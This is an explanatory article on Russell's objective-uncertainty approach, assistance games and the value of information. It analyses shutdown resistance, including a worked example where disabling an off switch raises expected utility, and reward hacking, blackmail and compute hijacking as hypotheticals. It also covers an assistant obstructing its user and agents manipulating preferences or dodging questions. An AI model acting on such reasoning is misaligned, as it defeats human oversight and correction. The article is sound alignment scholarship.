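# Objective uncertainty and expected utility maximization: what the proposal keeps, what it changes, and how it compares with limits on optimization

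## What is an expected utility maximizer, and what do its critics object to?

Objective uncertainty is an approach to designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which the machine is uncertain about what it ought to achieve. It holds a probability distribution over the goals people might have and treats human behaviour as evidence about which of them is right. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed the approach with colleagues since the mid-2010s. They meant it to address the danger that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal would pursue that goal at people's expense. A machine of this kind still picks the action with the highest expected utility, as decision theorists have long recommended. Some critics think the maximizing should be removed, while others would keep it and repair the goal. They often misunderstand each other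 because they use "the problem with utility maximizers" to mean at least four different problems.

### Expected utility

An agent, in AI, is anything that perceives and acts. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies the word to humans and robots, and also to corporations and thermostats. The agent has several actions open to it, and each action may lead to various outcomes. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

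$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given action $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that takes the action for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry has utility 10 without an umbrella and 5 with one, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

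If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same. But taking the umbrella now gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. Someone who writes a utility function for a machine could rank every outcome correctly and still get the wrong behaviour.

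### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the *standard model*. People define the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. The objective is fixed, meaning that the machine never treats it as possibly mistaken. A route planner, for example, gets a destination and a cost function, and finds the path that minimizes that function. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward function and learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The model has a strong record, including Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo's win over the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, and Russell wrote in 2022 that almost all AI systems at the time used this model.

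The description still fits much of how developers train large language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgments of sample answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that such a reward model is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for human preference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that proxies also commonly come from AI systems that label answers and programs that check them automatically.

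A system trained to get high scores does not necessarily calculate expected utilities when it acts. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that many deployed systems are too approximate for expected utility theory to analyse fully. So some criticisms of utility maximizers apply to the training of present systems, and others to an idealized agent that future systems may or may not resemble.

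### Four objections

The simplest complaint is *wrong objective*, meaning that the utility function contains a mistake or leaves out something people care about, and the machine does damage there as a side effect. *New paper: "Quantilizers"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes an example by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor in which an agent tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A designer could add a term for crashes, but it is hard to list everything that matters. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a self-driving car. A strict goal of safety would keep it in the garage, so the designer has to trade safety against progress, and then decide how much the car may annoy other drivers and how sharply it may brake with a passenger inside. Engineers can reset the system and correct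 the function in a laboratory, but once the car is on the road, a mistake has consequences before anyone corrects it.

*Over-optimization* can happen with a function that is nearly right. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to a question. The proxy reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a score for something irrelevant.

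| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the untuned model gives it | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Proxy reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The proxy seems to work well on ordinary output because it correctly ranks A above B, and C rarely appears. But it gives C, the worst answer, the highest reward of the three, so a maximizer picks C.

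We can use the same numbers to go beyond the paper and calculate how average acceptability changes as selection on the same proxy gets stronger. An answer drawn at random has an average acceptability of 0.74. Drawing four answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raises the average to 0.84, because A usually beats B. With a hundred draws, the average falls to 0.47, because C nearly always appears and wins whenever it does.

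This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal under strong optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that, past some point, further optimization against an imperfect reward model lowered performance under a better one. Not every flaw has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere but still ranks all outputs correctly, so no amount of selection makes the results worse. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimization finds, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) links this to how common very large errors are.

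Real cases fit the table less neatly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model through training on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.50 to 0.33. On a larger set of 320 examples, the trained model's accuracy was 0.43 lower than before training, and its answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. This looks like over-optimization, but the correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero during training, which suggests that the proxy was poor from the start and that *wrong objective* describes the failure at least as well.

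A third criticism is that almost any goal gives an agent *instrumental incentives* to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Winning is a good objective for a chess program that can only move pieces. But in Russell and Norvig's example, a program that could reason and act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power.

An expected utility maximizer can also have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose the chess program wins 90% of the games it finishes, and its operators will switch it off during one game in five. If a win has a utility of 1 and anything else has 0, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and disabling it has 0.9. The same reasoning applies to tasks other than chess. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes Russell as saying that a capable system will seek survival and resources "not for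 their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

"Almost any goal" needs qualifying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite formal results that expected utility maximizers with a wide range of utility functions seek power and resist shutdown, but these results require that the functions be unbounded in time and that the agent know the off switch exists. A route planner that stops once it has found a route has no such incentive. The incentive would also do no harm in a machine whose utility function already counted everything people stood to lose, so the objection depends partly on the objective being incomplete. If the objection is right, objectives with very different omissions should lead to the same few dangerous behaviours.

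The *wrong model* objection is more fundamental, because it denies that a utility function describes human values, or a good agent, at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income on one side should decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent such a person's values, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

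The usual defence of the claim that good agents maximize expected utility is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. One condition is that the agent can rank any two prospects, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires this. The dispute extends beyond AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, lists goods that resist comparison among four major challenges to the theory.

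AI researchers have mostly avoided the question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most use preferences in place of values and never define values. Its sample comes from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training on human preferences or feedback. This makes the result less surprising than it sounds, but it is still good evidence about the part of the field that trains language models.

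### Russell's remark on unconstrained variables

Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of $n$ variables, when the objective depends on only $k$ of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and one of those variables may be something people care about. People often quote this observation as though it supported the whole case against maximizers.

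The values are extreme for the same reason that a planning system would neglect clean air if it divided ten units of money between fast roads and clean air, with an objective that included only roads. Moving a unit from clean air to roads would always raise the score, so the best plan by that objective would spend all ten units on roads and none on clean air, even though the objective doesn't penalize clean air.

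Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a theorem close to this. It concerns a proxy that increases with every attribute it includes but omits some that matter. Under the paper's assumptions, if optimization of the proxy converges, it converges to a state where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The harm depends on how low those minimums are. Russell's "often" is safer as a claim about the real world, because optimization pushes an omitted variable only if that variable competes with the objective for something, such as money.

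The remark supports *wrong objective* most directly, since it starts from an omitted variable. Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* uses it this way. If an AI's target includes only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two quantities will make the system take human happiness into account. The remark also supports *over-optimization*, because the harm grows as the system approaches the extreme. A planner that moved only one unit from clean air to roads would do little damage.

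Russell's remark gives much less support to *instrumental incentives*. A working off switch is certainly a variable that most objectives fail to mention, but predicting which way the system will push it requires the separate argument about usefulness. Russell also listed self-preservation and the acquisition of resources as a separate problem just before making the remark. The remark doesn't support *wrong model* at all, because it assumes that some complete function of all $n$ variables would be the right one to optimize.

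### Changing the objective or limiting the optimization

Someone who wants to keep utility functions but avoid these failures can change what the agent maximizes or how hard it maximizes. The trading agent might learn that people mind market crashes, or it might limit itself to the kinds of trade that human traders ordinarily make, so that it is unlikely to cause a crash. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sort earlier proposals similarly, into attempts to learn the correct utility function and attempts to avoid the dangers of maximizing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise lists work on limiting optimization separately from work on learning the objective. Neither kind of change answers the objection that there is no correct utility function to find.

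Russell's three principles for beneficial machines replace the fixed objective function with uncertainty about human preferences, but the machine still maximizes as hard as before.

The main alternatives try to restrain the agent instead. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, rather than looking for the best one. Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of options, say the best tenth, in a trusted distribution such as the actions a human would be likely to take. An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward when it changes the world, or its own abilities, relative to some baseline. This formally alters the objective, but its purpose is to hold the agent back.

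## What does uncertainty about the objective change, and what does it keep?

Russell set out his three principles in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". The second is that the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and the third is that it ultimately has to learn about them from human behaviour.

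Russell means "maximize" literally. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the approach its mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they write that the robot "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". So the robot's aim of serving the human never changes, and it is uncertain only about the human's utility function. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn that this person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

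Russell compares uncertainty about the objective with uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of a machine's actions, which AI researchers accepted in the 1980s. He finds it unclear why most of them failed to notice that "there must also be uncertainty in the objective". Some were working on systems that recommend medical treatments. The best treatment depends on what the patient wants, and perhaps also on what relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, and a system can't know all of this when a case begins.

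The change to the mathematics is small. Let $\theta$ (theta) stand for one possible description of what the human wants, and $U_\theta$ for the utility function that goes with it. The machine gives each $\theta$ a probability, and the expected utility of an action $A$ becomes

$$EU(A) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta) \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U_\theta(o)$$

The inner sum is the ordinary expected utility of the action if $\theta$ is correct. The outer sum averages this over all the values $\theta$ might have, and the machine still picks the action with the highest total. If the machine gives one $\theta$ a probability of 1, the outer sum has a single term, which is the ordinary expected utility. Similarly, Russell writes that in the unlikely case that people manage to specify an objective completely and correctly, "we can recover the standard model as a special case". A machine that is certain of the *wrong*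 $\theta$ is also a standard-model machine, so the approach depends a good deal on the machine's initial probabilities.

The outer sum wouldn't change much by itself, since a machine that can learn nothing more about preferences can replace the possible utility functions with their average. Russell therefore thinks the main difference comes from information about preferences that the machine receives while running. A machine that may still receive such information can have a reason to ask before it acts and, under some conditions, to let people switch it off.

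### The assistance game

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, already let machines infer a person's goals by observing their behaviour, assuming it is optimal or nearly so, and working out which reward function would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this assumption rules out teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot also only watches, so it can't ask what a button does or try making a cup.

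They therefore treat the human and the robot as two players in a game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

- $S$, the set of possible states of the world
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$, given the current state and both actions
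- $\Theta$, the set of possible values of $\theta$
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the payoff, which is the same for both players
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, a prior probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later payoffs count for less

At the start, chance draws a state and a value of $\theta$ from the prior. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. At every step both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other one did. The robot can base its choices only on the states and actions so far. The best pair of policies, $\pi^H$ for the human and $\pi^R$ for the robot, is the pair that maximizes the expected discounted sum of payoffs:

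$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The human and the robot share the same payoff, so the human gains by teaching, the robot gains by learning, and the designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for teaching or learning. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, who have interests of their own. Because the robot in an assistance game has none, it can go wrong only through missing information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot's lack of other interests part of the game's definition, which doesn't show whether engineers can train a real system that way.

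In one of their examples, a robot helps a person make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

### How two players become one

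A Markov decision process is a standard model of a single agent acting over time. The agent sees the current state, acts and receives a reward, and the chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and the action. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't see part of the state. It has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part, and updates this belief as it makes observations.

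Games in which several players have private information are usually much harder to solve than a POMDP, because each player has to allow for everything the others may have seen. An assistance game is easier because the human's knowledge of $\theta$ is the only private information in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact, along with a construction by Nayyar and colleagues from 2013, to turn the game into a problem for one agent:

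1. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, which means the states and the actions so far. The coordinator doesn't see $\theta$.
2. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule with an action for every possible $\theta$. In the office example, the rule might be to make two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.4, two paperclips if it is above 0.6, and otherwise one of each.
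3. The human knows $\theta$, so they look up the right action and take it.
4. The coordinator sees the action and updates the belief about $\theta$ by Bayes' theorem. If the human makes one of each, $\theta$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

In symbols, if $b(\theta)$ is the belief before the human acts, the new belief is

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,P(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

where $P(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that someone with that $\theta$ would take the action $a^H$. The coordinator now faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in this POMDP with the same expected payoff. The robot has seen everything the coordinator has, so it can keep the same belief.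 They conclude that there is always a best pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief.

Solving a POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, given the belief. The solution to an assistance game is therefore still a policy that maximizes expected utility, with $\theta$ as one more unknown fact about the world. The reasoning that AI researchers adopted for uncertain states also works for uncertain goals.

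The single-agent problem can still be very hard, partly because the coordinator must choose a rule that gives the human's action for each possible value of $\theta$. With three actions and ten values of $\theta$, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, such rules at every step. The construction also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their policies before the human learns $\theta$, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a person this way. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows how much can depend on this agreement, using the case of a person who is still finding out which of several options is best and whose actions serve only as a code to inform the robot. The pair can learn as well as possible if they share the code, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently.

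A more practical route is to fix a model of how people behave and treat the human as part of the robot's environment, which reduces the problem to a single-agent POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Shah and colleagues (2020). This version requires no agreement between the human and the robot, but the robot's inferences about $\theta$ are only as good as the model of the human.

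### Why acting normally is not the best way to teach

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49 in the office example, so the person likes staples slightly more than paperclips. Someone who acts as if the robot weren't there makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 in total and one of each would be worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later.

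Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A person acting as if alone would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Expert behaviour is therefore not always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects expert behaviour.

The paper's numbers are enough to work out how much each arrangement is worth on average over all values of $\theta$, counting both players' output:

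| What the robot goes by | Average total payoff |
|---|---|
| A fixed objective that counts only paperclips | 46.5 |
| The prior alone, with no evidence from the human | 51.5 |
| The choice of a human who acts as if alone | 69.00 |
| The choice of a human who teaches | 69.27 |
| The true value of $\theta$ | 69.28 |

Most of the improvement comes from the robot treating the human's behaviour as evidence. Uncertainty without evidence helps a little, because the robot hedges by making 50 of each. Teaching adds only 0.27 on average, but that is nearly all the robot could still gain from knowing $\theta$ exactly. The theorem shows that teaching *can* beat expert behaviour, but the size of the benefit depends on the task.

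Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this with simulated humans who steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. An "expert" went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A "teacher" visited the other good area as well. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that learned from teachers did significantly better on all three measures, including how much reward they lost by not knowing the true function. In a further test, robots lost the least reward when they expected the human to act well but make some mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing by watching, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that would produce the same perfect path.

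This matters to designers because a machine that assumes people are acting normally will misread them if they naturally adapt their behaviour to teach it. In the office example, it would take one of each as proof that $\theta$ was exactly 0.5. That mistake is harmless because making 50 of each is the right response anyway, but a similar mistake in another task could lead to the wrong response.

### Uncertain utility before assistance games

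Decision theorists had considered uncertain utility functions long before 2016. In 1974 Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot presented a theory of *adaptive utility*, in which people are unsure of their own utility functions and learn about them from experience by Bayesian updating. Someone who has never eaten a durian, for example, doesn't know how much they would enjoy one, and may have reason to buy one partly to find out. The decision maker still maximizes expected utility, but the expectation is also taken over the utility functions they might have.

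Computer scientists studied a version of the problem in which a machine is unsure about somebody else's utility function. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, observed that decision theory had traditionally left out this kind of uncertainty and proposed treating a person's utility for an outcome like any other unknown quantity. They worked on decisions about prenatal testing, where outcomes combine the choice of test, the health of the fetus, a possible miscarriage and other factors. There were 108 possible outcomes, or 66 after simplification. Interviewers could cover about ten an hour, so even the shorter list would take more than six hours, and people's answers become less consistent as they tire.

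Chajewska and Koller addressed this by learning a probability distribution over utility functions from a database of other people's utility functions, grouped into types of people with similar values. A system could then start from this distribution and ask a new patient far fewer questions. A machine's prior over human preferences could also come from such a database, although the method works only if the new patient resembles the people in it.

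*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) came closer still to the assistance game. The hidden state in its model is the user's utility function. At each step the system either makes a decision for the user or asks another question, and every question carries a penalty. A typical question is whether the user would prefer some outcome for certain to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The model allows for mistaken answers.

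Boutilier used a POMDP because it lets the system plan several questions ahead. Earlier methods chose one question at a time, based on how much its answer was likely to improve the decision. But sometimes no single answer would change the decision, while two answers together would. A system that plans only one question ahead then assigns no value to asking, so it doesn't ask.

So AI researchers had built machines with uncertain objectives, and had even used POMDPs for them, fourteen years before the CIRL paper. This is consistent with Russell's complaint that researchers overlooked the issue "for the most part". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added a human who acts in the same world as the machine and can choose to teach it, whereas Boutilier's user only answers questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, in which a machine helps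 someone whose goal it can't see but treats that person as part of the environment.

The earlier research also found a problem that assistance games inherit. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) points out that when a machine averages over possible utility functions, its decisions depend on how those functions are written down. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) note the underlying fact that a person's preferences determine a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which choices have the highest expected utility.

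Suppose the office robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the person values only paperclips, at 1 each, and a 40% chance that they value only staples, also at 1 each. The expected utility is 54 for making 90 paperclips, 50 for making 50 of each, and 36 for making 90 staples, so the robot makes paperclips. If we multiply the utilities for staples by ten, they still describe the same preferences, but the three options now have expected utilities of 54, 230 and 360, so the robot makes staples.

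A common remedy is to give the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 under every hypothesis. In the example this restores the original choice, but it also assumes that as much is at stake for a staple-lover as for a paperclip-lover. Watching the person can't confirm this, because both versions of the staple-lover would behave the same way. A footnote in Boutilier's 2002 paper mentions the problem and suggests that worried readers think of the utilities as sums of money. That works for some commercial decisions. For human preferences in general, the designer has to choose a common scale, and Russell's third principle gives little help with the choice.

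### Solving assistance games at scale

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, built a much larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help. The building space has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten kinds of block (including air), and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the building and lose one for each incorrect change.

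A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), did badly at this. When an assistant knows nothing about the goal, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so PPO mainly learned to do nothing. The best of four variants built about 7% of the house. One variant rewarded the assistant only for points from its own actions, which made it slightly more active. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Without a shared payoff, the assistant has a reason to get in the person's way.

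Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the actions so far to predict which kind of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to look ahead and choose an action. The assistant needs only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, so it doesn't have to list $10^{400}$ houses. Working with a simulated human on houses it hadn't seen in training, it built 27% of the structure and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

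The results also depended on the simulated human. Models that assumed people build as efficiently as possible predicted real players poorly and finished houses much faster than the players did. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results from a model that combined planning with imitation of five real players recorded over 18 sessions.

They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One learned to predict the builder's next action, much as code-completion tools do, and another had further training to imitate an expert human helper. A simulated human needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. When real people built the same house with different helpers, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed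 significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it would remove the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply here because people can't easily judge a single step to the left or right in isolation. The results are good evidence that computers can find useful approximate solutions to large assistance games, which many researchers had doubted. They are much weaker evidence that machines can learn what people want in general, because the participants had a blueprint that specified their goal precisely, the goals in training and testing came from the same collection of houses, and the program could check every block against the right answer during training.

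Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions, and the hidden $\theta$ would be a description of a task the user wants done. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect such an assistant to ask more clarifying questions than one trained with RLHF, and to have less to gain from fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. But the judge's verdict would still be a proxy, and an assistant trained to maximize it might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

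## Is an uncertain objective the same as an average of the possible ones?

When a machine can learn nothing more about its objective, the answer is yes, and the proof takes two lines. Start with the formula for expected utility when $\theta$ is unknown, then add up over the hypotheses before adding up over the outcomes:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta) \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U_\theta(o)$$

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,\bar{U}(o), \qquad \text{where } \bar{U}(o) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,U_\theta(o)$$

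$\bar{U}$ is an ordinary utility function that gives each outcome the average of its utilities under the different hypotheses. A machine that took $\bar{U}$ as its fixed objective would make the same choices as the uncertain machine.

Suppose a machine has to choose between three plans and considers two hypotheses about what people want:

| | Hypothesis 1 (probability 0.6) | Hypothesis 2 (probability 0.4) | Average |
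|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Plan B | −5 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Plan C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the machine has to choose at once, it picks C, the only plan that can't do harm. But uncertainty alone doesn't make a machine cautious. Suppose C is worth only 1 under both hypotheses, and the machine is just as uncertain as before. It now picks B, because B's expected value of 1.8 is more than 1, even though B is harmful under the hypothesis the machine thinks more likely.

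Russell conceded the mathematical point in 2022 but replied that an uncertain objective cannot be replaced by an average of the possible ones when more evidence about the true objective may arrive.

The three plans show why. With the original numbers, suppose the machine can ask which hypothesis is right before it chooses, and asking reduces utility by 1. It will carry out plan A if the answer is hypothesis 1 and plan B if the answer is hypothesis 2. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 − 1 = 9.8, compared with 2 for choosing C without asking. A machine that kept only the averages would choose C whatever the person told it.

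Asking is still worthwhile when the answer is sometimes wrong, as long as it is right more than about 63% of the time under each hypothesis. If it is right 90% of the time, the net gain from asking is about 7.6.

### Averaging too early

A designer can take the invalid step by accident. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the example of an agent that thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and then does the right thing, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask.

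But suppose the designer writes the formula so that the agent judges its later actions by its *present* average. One cake then counts as 0.5 and three deaths as 1.5, even after the agent learns which is right. The agent values asking at only 1, less than the 1.5 it assigns to killing three people, so it kills them without asking. Armstrong says this error is obvious in a toy model but easy to make without noticing.

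His corrected formula weights each utility function $u$ by the probability that it is the right one in the world $w$ where the agent ends up:

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a) \sum_{u} u(w)\,P(u \text{ is correct} \mid w)$$

Here $e$ is the evidence so far and $a$ is the action. A description of a world includes whatever people have told the agent, so the value of baking a cake can depend on whether someone had asked for cake or for something else.

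The inner sum is still a single number for each world. So even a machine that keeps learning can be described as maximizing one fixed function, provided the function depends on the evidence as well as the outcome. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows a related result for machines that act over many steps and can't observe their rewards. Replacing the unknown reward with an average "effective reward" doesn't change any policy's expected utility.

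In principle, then, a designer could build the same machine within the standard model by specifying in advance how every possible human behaviour should affect the value of every outcome. Nobody could write this function by hand, but a prior and an update rule generate it automatically. The two approaches therefore differ greatly in practice, even though both produce a machine that maximizes expected utility.

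### The value of information

The gain from asking is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Under this theorem, an expected utility maximizer never expects to do worse by receiving free information before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

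Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof in a convenient form. Let $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ be the possible answers to a question, and let $EU(A \mid E_k)$ be the expected utility of action $A$ once the agent has learned $E_k$. The agent's current probabilities are an average of the probabilities it would have after each answer, so the two options are worth:

$$\text{Choose now:} \quad \max_{A} \sum_{k} P(E_k)\,EU(A \mid E_k)$$

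$$\text{Learn first:} \quad \sum_{k} P(E_k)\,\max_{A} EU(A \mid E_k)$$

An agent that learns the answer before choosing can pick the best action for each answer, while an agent that chooses now has to pick one action for all of them. The agent that learns first could still pick the same action every time, so its expected value can't be lower. With the three plans, the expected value is 2 for choosing now and 10.8 for learning first. The difference of 8.8 is the value of the information, and the machine would accept a loss of up to that much to get a reliable answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses the same reasoning for a machine that learns from a person's decision to switch it off.

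The theorem has several assumptions, and some of them may fail for real machines.

Learning can change more than the agent's beliefs. In Schwarz's example, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography reasonably prefers not to read a plot summary first, because it would spoil the novel. When a machine asks people about their preferences, the question may change those preferences. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, worries that a machine might even have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

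**The uninformed choice has no special link to the facts.** In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would choose without any information, and put a dollar in that box. Someone then offers you a note saying where the dollar is, which you think is 90% reliable. You can expect to get the dollar if you ignore the note, but only 90 cents on average if you follow it. A machine could be in a similar position if its operators had made plans based on what it would do without asking.

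**The agent can't steer the answer.** Armstrong imagines an agent that has worked out that people will say "cake" if it asks, but that the agent will remain undecided if it doesn't. Asking is then worth 1 and staying ignorant is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. A proper Bayesian agent couldn't be in this state, because if it knew what it would learn, it should already believe it. Armstrong therefore requires that no action change the *expected* probability that a given utility function is correct, whatever other facts the agent may learn. A learning system that breaks this rule has a motive to avoid some questions and to seek convenient answers to others.

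**The agent maximizes expected utility with precise probabilities.** Neth points out that a designer might prefer a machine that pays special attention to the worst case. Under some decision theories of this kind, an agent should refuse free information because it might be misleading. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

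**The agent is certain that it will update correctly.** Neth doubts that any advanced machine will be certain of this. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, which puts it in at least the same class of difficulty as the travelling salesperson problem, and a sensible machine would also allow for faults in its own hardware. If there is any chance of updating incorrectly, however small, there is some situation in which an expected utility maximizer should refuse free information.

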